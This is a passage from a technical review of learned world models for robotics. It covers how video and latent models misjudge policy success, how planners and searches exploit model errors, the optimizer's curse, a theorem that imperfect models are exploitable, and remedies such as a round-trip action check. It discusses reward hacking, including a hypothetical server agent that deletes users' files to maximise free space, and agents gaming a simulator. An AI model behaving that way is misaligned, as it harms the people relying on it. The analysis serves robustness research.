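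GigaWorld-1 reaches a similar conclusion from far more data. Ma and colleagues used 324,000 short rollouts from entries to a public competition. In each episode, a policy and a video model interacted over 20 to 30 rollouts. People scored each episode from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome got 3 if it was also visually and physically accurate and 2 if it was flawed, while a video with the wrong outcome got at most 1. The best simulators stayed faithful to the robot's actions over a long episode, and they were not always the most realistic-looking.

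### Too many failures or too many successes

The Veo model underestimated the policies' success rates. A task usually needs several things to go right, so errors in simulating contact probably turn successes into failures more often than the reverse. If the underestimate is about the same for every policy, it doesn't harm the ranking.

Other models make the opposite mistake and are too optimistic, as Dreamer 4's developers expected from training mostly on successes. In most robot recordings the object rises after the gripper closes, so a model may show it rising even when the gripper has missed. Yin and colleagues found that invented successes were the most common error in models trained on human demonstrations. Tu and colleagues found that all six earlier models they tested followed the robot's actions less accurately in failed runs than in successful ones.

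Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced WorldGym's approach in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They found that their model underestimated actions like those in its training data and overestimated unfamiliar ones, though it still ranked policies correctly when they compared it with LIBERO, a hand-built simulator. These errors are worse for a planner than Veo's general pessimism, because they bias it toward unfamiliar actions.

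The judge can add to the problem. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge from three frames per video whether a task had succeeded. They checked it on 48 recordings of real robots, half of them failures. It recognized all 24 successes but counted six of the failures as successes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, counted the errors episode by episode. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality. Li and colleagues then replayed the actions from all 240 episodes in their own model, DreamTrue, and in an earlier one, Ctrl-World, and people judged the videos:

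| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right even though it got 23 of the 240 episodes wrong, because its false successes and false failures nearly cancel. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, which included recordings from RoboTwin 2.0. The result also isn't direct evidence about real robots, since a conventional simulator has its own errors.

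DreamTrue and HF-WM reduce invented successes without new recordings of failures. Their developers altered the actions in successful recordings, for example so that the gripper closes in the wrong place, and had each model generate the outcome. There is no real video to compare these outcomes with, but some mistakes are obvious without one, such as an object hanging in the air after the gripper lets go. Li and colleagues trained a second model on human labels of such defects and used its scores to improve DreamTrue. The share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6% on a test with 160 altered action sequences.

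PlayWorld collected real failures instead. A vision-language model generated tasks with the objects on a table, and a robot tried them, often clumsily, for up to eight hours without supervision. Yin and colleagues compared models trained on six hours of this play and on six hours of human demonstrations. Both predicted successful runs about equally well, but the model trained on robot play was better at predicting missed grasps, slips and collisions. Failure data do not always help, though. A model trained on six hours of people playing freely with the objects gave the worst predictions of policy success, possibly because the people's movements differed too much from the policies' movements.

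### From ranking policies to choosing plans

A high correlation shows that a model can replace many real trials for comparing policies like those already tested. This supports a limited form of the second premise. But it leaves planning largely untested, partly because a success rate averages over many episodes, so errors in some can cancel errors in others. A planner chooses one plan for one situation, where the model's error isn't averaged out.

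Errors on single episodes also matter more when good plans are rare. In that test, 40% of all episodes were successes, and 88% of the episodes that DreamTrue showed as successes really were. If only one in ten of a planner's candidate plans would work, and DreamTrue's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, only 54% of the plans it approved would work. With Ctrl-World's error rates, the figure would be 35%. This calculation assumes that the planner picks at random among the approved plans, and a search for the highest score could do worse.

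The policies in these comparisons also differed widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Near the end of a search, the remaining candidates may all look good and differ only in details. The Veo model ranked policies less reliably when they were close in quality, as they were with new objects.

Tu and colleagues also tested HF-WM as part of a planner on 90 simulated household tasks. At each decision, a policy proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted their outcomes, and a separate model scored them. Choosing the sequence with the best score raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%. Tu and colleagues had retrained HF-WM for these tasks, and the four candidates may have been too similar for any evaluator to help much. Still, the gain was only 2.2 points, despite the earlier version's correlation of 0.983 between policies.

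None of the policies in the ranking tests were trained inside the model that evaluated them, so they could not have adapted to its errors. Yin and colleagues trained policies inside PlayWorld, which improved real success rates by up to 65%. With prolonged training, however, policies could keep improving in the model while doing worse on the real robot.

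## Exploitability: why a search finds the model's mistakes

A policy that keeps improving in the model while getting worse in reality is exploiting the model's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known example and helped make "model exploitation" a standard phrase.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play. The model compresses each frame to 64 numbers, then predicts the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search over the policy's 1,088 parameters.

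In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the model's monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy could read the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. Their model outputs a probability distribution for the next state, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the samples from it vary. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it on 100 episodes of the real game:

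| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better than random in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. But the team could only tell that 1.15 was the best temperature by playing the real game, and that kind of test is unsafe when a failed attempt does permanent damage.

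### Exploitation, inaccuracy and a bad reward

The top row of the table shows a slightly different problem from the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The model is wrong, but almost any policy survives in it, so the search has nothing to exploit. Exploitation requires errors that differ between candidates, so that the planner can choose a plan *because* the model overestimates it.

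Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured this difference in goal-image planners. They split the error in the predicted outcome of plan k into two parts:

eₖ = ē + dₖ

Here ē is the average error over all the candidate plans and dₖ is the remaining error specific to plan k. The shared part shifts all the predictions together and barely affects their order. Lu and colleagues saved 128 candidate plans from each starting position and ran them all in a simulator to find out which was best. They then trained the models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only seven. In one case, a cube-moving task, the error fell by 23% and the planner changed its choice in 80% of the tests. The new choice was better in 13% of the tests and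 worse in 16%.

A badly chosen reward causes a different failure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use *reward hacking* for cases where optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor results on the true one. If the agent on the shared server is rewarded only for free space, it will delete files even if its model is perfect. Its prediction is correct, but the server's users dislike the result. A more accurate model would help an agent that deletes files because it underestimates the risk, but would not help this one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends keeping the model and the planner conceptually separate because otherwise it is hard to tell whether wrong predictions or a wrong objective caused a failure.

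### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In the Doom example, the model had learned only from random play, so its errors are not surprising. Lutter and colleagues found exploitation even in a model that had apparently learned the relevant physics. The task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In ordinary rollouts, the model predicted that the ball and cup would collide, but the planner, which used the cross-entropy method, found action sequences that sent the ball through the bottom of the cup.

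They also planned with a model of a simulated human body, and the search found a way to make the body float in mid-air. This is a weaker example because the model's ordinary rollouts were obviously wrong too.

One cause of such errors is that training inputs usually obey constraints that the model's own predictions can break. For instance, a model may represent an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares always add up to 1 in the training data. After several predicted steps, the two numbers may no longer correspond to any angle. The model was never trained on such inputs, so its predictions from them are more or less arbitrary, and a search can pick the ones that happen to give a high reward.

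Making the model more accurate on average does not necessarily close these gaps. In the cup task, planning earned a high reward only when the model predicted in coarse time steps, even though the model's error was about ten times as large as with finer steps. The ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters for catching it, but the ball must not pass through the cup.

Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner expected with the reward it got. With an exact simulator, the planner rarely expected too much. With learned models it often did, and for the human body it did so at nearly every step. The comparison needs the exact simulator because planners can be too optimistic for reasons other than model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners overestimated their returns by between 2.05 and 2.56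 points, mainly because their value estimates were trained in a way that favoured high values. The planner that used only gradients was the least optimistic at the shortest planning horizon and the most optimistic at the two longer ones, though the differences were small. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the common worry that gradient methods are especially vulnerable to model errors. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, repeats that worry for policy training.

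### The selection effect

A search can favour overestimated plans even when the model has no systematic flaw. Suppose that many plans are equally good, and that the model's score for each is its real value plus an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single score is biased, but the highest score probably belongs to a plan with a large positive error:

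| Number of plans | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006, and the case of three plans is their own example, which *Optimizer's curse*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes. The figures for 10 and 100 come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, supply a formula that works for any number n from 2 to 100 million:

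expected overestimate ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the model's errors. If the model's scores are typically off by 5 points, the winner among 1,000 plans will look about 16 points better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm, in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, that the effect is smaller when the plans' real values differ. This is because a better plan often wins without a lucky error. The effect is also smaller when similar plans share the same error, as they usually do, because 1,000 plans then behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

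By itself, the selection effect makes the chosen plan do worse than its score predicted, but it doesn't lead to a bad choice. If all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. If they differ, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet as long as the errors for all plans are equally large.

The harm comes when the model is less certain about some plans than others. Suppose there are ten familiar plans with a real value of 5, which the model scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. There are also unfamiliar plans with a real value of 3, which it scores with a standard deviation of 1. The planner takes the highest score:

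| Unfamiliar plans in the search | Chance that one of them wins | Average predicted value of the winner | Average real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 29% | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 6.3 | 3.3 |

The larger search returns worse plans that the model rates more highly. A planner could avoid this by considering only plans similar to those in its training data, but then it could hardly improve on them. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe this dilemma for self-driving cars. A car might do better than its training data by braking later or pulling out earlier than competent drivers do, but records of competent driving contain few examples of what happens when a car does either.

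The problem also gets worse near the end of a search, when the remaining candidates tend to be nearly tied and small errors decide between them. Lu and colleagues found that adding candidates soon stopped improving results when they chose by the model's predictions, but kept improving them when they chose by the true outcomes. They then averaged the scores of three separately trained models, with a penalty for disagreement. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, this raised success from 89.6% with one model to 92.0%. Giving one model three times as many candidates led to 89.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the extra computation was more useful for cancelling errors than for searching further.

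Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share, and rescoring the winning plan with a second model does not reliably catch them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that accurate, well-calibrated models can predict gains that do not exist, even when a model trained on separate data checks the decision. Two models that simplify the world in the same way can overestimate the same plan.

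### Every imperfect model reverses some ranking

The selection effect depends on the search and on how the errors are spread. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, instead asks whether a model *could* mislead a planner, whatever search it uses. Let J be the real value of a policy and Ĵ its value in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the model *exploitable* if there are two policies, A and B, for which

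J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

The server's model meets this definition because compressing is actually 5.8 points better than deleting, but the model rates deleting 4.1 points better. A model that put the risk at 20% would have a slightly larger error, but it would not meet the definition with these two policies.

The main theorem says that on a rich enough set of policies, every model is exploitable unless it is one of two exceptions:

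- A *trivial* model gives every policy the same value. The Doom model at a temperature of 0.1 comes close to this.
- An *order-equivalent* model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. The corridor robot's model, which predicted the wrong rooms but the right values, is order-equivalent as long as the rewards stay the same.

A set of policies is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all policies whose return is within a small distance of the best possible. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't help.

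The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two decisions. Suppose that each morning the server has either a full disk or a slow database, and the agent can fix the problem or leave it. It fixes a full disk with probability p and a slow database with probability q. The model confuses how often the two repairs succeed, so it gets their importance the wrong way round:

J = 2p + q and Ĵ = p + 2q

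| Policy | p | q | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The model is right that both repairs are worth making, yet it reverses A and B. The general proof goes like this:

1. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. It therefore has a gradient, the direction in which the value rises fastest. In the example, the gradients are (2, 1) in reality and (1, 2) in the model.
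2. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, there is a small change that raises the real value and lowers the value in the model. A small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks the wrong way round.
3. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region of policies, the algebra of such ratios forces them to do so everywhere. Any change that improves one value then improves the other, so the model is order-equivalent.

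The same argument covers reward hacking, where two rewards share one set of transitions. Skalse and colleagues had already proved a special case, that on a rich set of policies, any two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking. If a model wrongly ranks policy B above policy A, then a reward for the states and actions that B visits more often than A does will produce the same ranking in the real world. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be restated as model exploitation. For example, a reward for pressing a left button conflicts with a reward for pressing a right button, but no error about what happens after the press can change the value of pressing either one.

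### The safe horizon

An imperfect model may reverse only policies of nearly equal value, which matters little. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if A is better than B by more than ε in reality and B is better than A by more than ε in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

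H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest share of the probability that the model misplaces for any action in any state. The formula comes from the tight version of the simulation lemma. With a tolerance of 1:

- If δ = 0.01, then H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11.
- If δ = 0.0001, then H = (2 + √40,000) / 2 = 101.

So a planner using a model with a hundredth of the error can plan about nine times as far ahead. For Dreamer's effective horizon of 333, δ would have to be about 0.000009.

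These limits look especially strict because the tolerance stays at 1 while the highest possible return grows with the horizon. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible return, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of about 12, and an error of 0.0001 allows about 1,100.

No one can improve the formula without further assumptions. Suppose the machine that illustrated the simulation lemma has two buttons, a safe one and a risky one with a 1% chance of breaking the machine permanently, and the model swaps them. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10, so the reversal exactly equals the tolerance.

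### How much the theorem proves

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is less alarming than the title suggests. It proves that a reversed pair exists, but a planner is only looking for the best policy. In the example with two repairs, the best policy is to make both every time (p = q = 1), and a search in the wrong model would find it. The reversal between A and B would matter only if the agent had to choose between the repairs, for instance because it had time for just one.

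The reversal can also be tiny. The theorem applies equally to a terrible model and to one that is wrong in the tenth decimal place. Even large errors don't always cause large reversals. The paper compares several pairs of models in a small problem where the highest possible return is 10 and the policies vary in only one number:

| Largest share of misplaced probability (δ) | Largest reversal | Largest reversal the formula allows |
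|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The least accurate model here reverses the order of the policies by a much smaller margin than the model above it. The size of the reversal depends on where a model's errors are, as in the tests of decision-relevant error.

Most planners also compare a finite list of plans, which the theorem does not cover. On a finite list, a model can be wrong without reversing the order of any two plans, like the server's model with a 20% risk. The paper does show that a guarantee Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards fails for models. But its counterexample is not dangerous, because every possible model ranks the three policies in it correctly. One policy always earns the highest reward, another always earns nothing, and the third falls in between.

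The definition is too lenient when the model scores a bad action only slightly above a better one. Suppose the server's model estimates the risk of deletion at 4.6%. Deleting then scores 4.94 and compressing 4.8, so the agent deletes and loses 5.8 points on average. This doesn't count as exploitation with a tolerance of 1, because the scores differ by only 0.14. Such losses can't exceed twice the tolerance within the safe horizon, but they can be large beyond it.

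*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a more practical test, which counts reward hacking only when the optimized policy does worse than some base policy, such as typical human driving. By this test, a world model could rank two mediocre policies in the wrong order and still pass, if the planner's final choice was better than what the agent would have done without the model. In Doom, with random play as the base policy, the agents trained at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 fail, but the margin could be due to chance. The other three agents pass easily.

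The theorem and the safe horizon also assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can see the true state. They have not yet been extended to continuous movements or partly hidden states. For open-world actions, δ is the harder problem, because it is the model's largest error over every action in every state. On the shared server, those actions include deletions that nobody has tried, so nobody can calculate how far ahead the agent can safely plan.

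## What happens to plans when the search runs longer

Under the exploitability theorem, an imperfect model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but a real search won't necessarily end with a plan the model overrates. Researchers can measure how often searches do end that way if they have an exact simulator to use in place of the real world. They pause a search at several points, run its current plan in the simulator, and compare the outcome with the model's prediction.

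### A chemical reactor and a running animal

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a world model on about half a million steps of data from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour without exceeding a pressure limit. They started from a conventional controller's plan and optimized it in the model with 10,000 steps of gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts all the actions slightly in the direction that improves the predicted result fastest. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulated reactor, the outcome differed greatly from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

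The team also tracked predicted and real rewards during a search. In Cart Pole, where each step of a plan has one number, the two stayed close. For a simulated running animal, where each step has six, gradient search kept the predicted reward high while the real reward fell. The cross-entropy method (CEM) had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Their remedy was to penalize unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded stretches of states and actions, and lowered a plan's score according to how much the network changed it. Gradient search, which had failed completely with the running animal, achieved an average return of 12,796 with the penalty, and CEM's average rose from 10,955 to 12,967. These averages cover only 15 episodes with a spread of about 3,000, so CEM's improvement may be partly chance.

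*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) found a similar contrast with DINO-WM, which plans towards a goal image. In a simple maze, the gap between predicted and real distance to the goal grew during gradient search, but there was practically no gap with CEM. Results like this made CEM look fairly safe from model exploitation.

### Executing the plan after every round

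Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, showed that CEM is not safe in general. They ran the usual search with the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, using 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they executed the current plan from the same starting state, without replanning. In two of the three tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door into another room. In the third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

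The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks. But on Wall, the real success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. On the other two tasks the decline was small, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

To see why, the team executed 50 candidates from the same round on Wall. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost. At round 20, it was 44%. CEM discards plans that really are bad in the early rounds, but later it increasingly keeps plans whose cost the model underestimates.

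Tian and colleagues then tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. They included JEPA-WM, another goal-image model, and MPPI, a search that averages all its candidates and gives the cheaper ones more weight. For each combination, they counted the problems that the plan of some round solved, and how many of these the final plan failed:

| Model | Task | Search | Solved in some round | Failed at the end | Share lost |
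|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| *LeWorldModel* | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| *LeWorldModel* | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| *LeWorldModel* | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| *LeWorldModel* | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| *LeWorldModel* | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
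| *LeWorldModel* | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six, including all three models on the block-pushing task Push-T, lost at most 8%, so a long search is not harmful in itself.

The last column somewhat overstates the harm because it compares the final plan with the best of 30, so a search whose plans merely fluctuated would also lose some problems. On Cube, CEM solved 152 of 200 problems in at least one round and 127 in the final round, but its best single round solved about 136, so most of the loss is fluctuation. On Wall there is a real decline, from about 83 problems solved in round 11 to 58 in round 30.

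The Wall result comes from an unusual mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the search exploited this by choosing oversized actions. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82% and the share lost fell to 5%. Four of the seven bad combinations involve Wall, so this mistake may account for part of the pattern. But the model's prediction error on test data, the usual check, was normal, and the problem appeared only when its plans were executed.

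### Why the bad plans are hard to detect

Tian and colleagues tried several scores for filtering out such plans before executing them. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Novelty scores, which measure how unusual the predicted states are compared with the training data, reached at most 0.56 and 0.63. Novelty scores fail because the search looks for plans whose predicted end resembles the goal image, which is an ordinary picture. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is.

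Limiting the actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It did not change the share on Cube, where nearly all the actions were already within that range and only their combination was misleading.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts from them. It works like this:

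1. Before any planning, train a small network g on recorded data. It receives two consecutive latent states and estimates the action that led from one to the other.
2. During the search, roll out each candidate in the world model as usual.
3. Apply g to each pair of consecutive predicted states. The result is the action that would normally cause such a change.
4. Measure how far it is from the planned action, averaged over the H steps of the plan: r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²
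5. Add this mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ, and let the search continue with the new cost: ĉ + λr

The weight λ is β · σ(ĉ)/σ(r), where σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in that round. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In these models each predicted step covers a block of five actions, and s(aₜ) is their sum. The network estimates only the sum because different sequences can have the same result. For example, an agent may end up in the same place whether it goes left and then right or right and then left, so the network can't infer the order from the states before and after the block.

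Suppose a plan's actions on Wall add up to 10 units, but the predicted states show a movement that normally takes only 5. The mismatch raises the plan's cost, even though the predicted states look normal.

The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to outweigh the model's mistake about two competing plans:

λ [r(bad) − r(good)] > ĉ(good) − ĉ(bad)

This is easier than detection, which needs one threshold that works for all problems. The table shows success rates in percent without replanning:

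| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| CEM, stopped at its best round | 56 | 68 | 80 |
| CEM with the check, 30 rounds | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| CEM, 60 rounds | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| CEM with the check, 60 rounds | 65 | 82 | 80 |

The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. With JEPA-WM on Wall, it raised MPPI's success rate from 56% to 94%. A more familiar remedy, penalizing disagreement among five models, reached 61% success with DINO-WM on Wall.

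Even with the check, doubling the number of rounds on Wall lowered success from 76% to 65%, so exploitation continued, but more slowly. Where the search had lost few problems, the check did not significantly raise success and sometimes lowered it, as with JEPA-WM on Push-T, where success fell from 67% to 52%.

### Ranking plans and improving them

A model that misleads a long search may still be good at comparing plans from another source. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In their three-level model, H-JEPA, the upper two levels choose intermediate goals and the lowest chooses movements. H-JEPA's standard planner starts from random plans and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps.

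Liu and colleagues first executed plans from different stages of this search at 720 points along the robot's routes. The real distance to the current goal, measured between latent states, was 25.3 before the search, 23.0 after ten steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, so nearly all the real improvement came in the first ten steps. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

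They then took 300 saved states and executed eight plans from each of three sources. One source was recorded actions from similar states. Another was a proposer that had learned from the recordings which actions lead to which goals. The third was the gradient search, run eight times. The same unchanged model scored all the plans:

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | How often the model picked the best of eight | Real distance for its pick | Average gap between real and predicted distance |
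|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposer | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The model's scores were no better than chance (12.5%) at identifying the best plan among the results of a long search. They were informative for plans from the other two sources. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but its pick from them was the worst of the three sources because many recorded actions lead somewhere other than the current goal.

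Part of the drop to −0.03 may simply be because eight finished searches produce plans of similar quality, which are hard for any model to rank. But that would not explain why the plans' predicted distances were too low by 17.4 on average.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by writing the predicted cost of a plan a as its true cost minus the model's optimism ε about it:

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

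When the model compares two given plans, the difference in their scores is

C_pred(a) − C_pred(b) = [C_true(a) − C_true(b)] − [ε(a) − ε(b)]

Any overestimate that the two plans share cancels out when they are compared, like the shared errors that Lu and colleagues measured. The ranking is therefore wrong only if the worse plan is overestimated more than the better one, by a margin larger than the real difference between them.

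Gradient search instead follows the direction in which the predicted cost falls fastest:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The first term on the right makes the plan better, and the second increases how much the model overestimates it. The search can't distinguish the two, so the second term can dominate once the easy real improvements run out. This depends on how quickly the overestimate changes from plan to plan, and even a small error can change quickly.

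Suppose a plan consists of 100 choices, each +1 or −1, and the model is too optimistic by 0.1 about every +1 and too pessimistic by 0.1 about every −1. In plans written without using the model, these errors mostly cancel, and the total error is typically around 1. If the true values of two such plans differ by 4, the model will almost always rank them correctly. But a search can change every choice to +1, which makes the model too optimistic by 10, and it will do so even if the change makes the plan worse by 9.

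CEM doesn't use gradients, but the argument covers it too, because each round moves the candidates towards whatever scored well in the last. For any list of candidates, the same equation limits the damage. If the search picks plan a although b is truly the best, then C_pred(a) ≤ C_pred(b), and therefore

C_true(a) − C_true(b) ≤ ε(a) − ε(b)

So the loss is at most the spread of the model's errors over the list. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost limits the loss, and adds that only underestimated costs are harmful. The spread stays small for a short list of ordinary plans, but a long search selects for the plans that widen it.

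CriticJEPA, the planner that Liu and colleagues built on this idea, generates plans with the learned proposer and uses the model mainly to choose among them. It can also improve each plan with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, much as MuZero's policy prior keeps its search near familiar moves. In the maze, H-JEPA's own planner succeeded in 67.6% of episodes. Executing a single proposal succeeded in 44.7%, choosing among many in 78.7%, and choosing after five gradient steps in 89.1%. This last method used 1/26 as much computation as the original search.

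In a separate test on one model, the success rate was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The rise is clear, but the later decline could be chance, because each figure covers only 150 episodes. On a cube-moving task, H-JEPA's search succeeded about half the time, while a single proposal succeeded every time, so the world model wasn't needed as an evaluator.

### When more search helps

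Replanning changes the picture considerably. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, varied the size of the search for a planner that replans. These are the success rates of *LeWorldModel* with CEM, in percent:

| Rollouts per plan | 30 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 33.8 | 57.8 | 80.5 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
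| Reacher | 55.8 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| Two-Room | 57.8 | 71.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Cube | 53.8 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 65.8 | 67.6 |

More search helped on every task, although the last increase, which more than quadrupled the number of rollouts, added at most three points. The result on Reacher, where the agent moves a two-jointed arm, is the most surprising, because Tian and colleagues had found that a long search with the same kind of model but no replanning failed on 47% of the problems it had solved earlier.

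Tian and colleagues also tested replanning. On Wall, CEM solved 88% of problems by its second plan, almost the same as with the check. But the standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%. Boney and colleagues found that replanning can worsen exploitation when each search starts from the previous plan, because each search then adds more rounds of optimization to the same plan.

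Replanning also works only if the agent can still try again after following the first plan. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can walk back, but some mistakes cannot be undone.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a failing planner needs more search. They take a task with a known solution, usually from a recorded demonstration, and compute the solution's predicted cost. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the search tried, the search missed a plan it would have chosen, and trying more plans may help. Otherwise, the model gave a failing plan a predicted cost at least as low as the solution's, and more search is unlikely to fix that.

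With DINO-WM on Push-T, the search had missed the solution in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it had missed the solution in none of the 67 failures. Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. Successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112, although the predicted cost fell in 108 of the tasks.

The difference depends on the model as well as the task. Storing DINO-WM's predictor with only 6 bits per number raised the share of Push-T failures caused by wrong scores from 22% to 80%.

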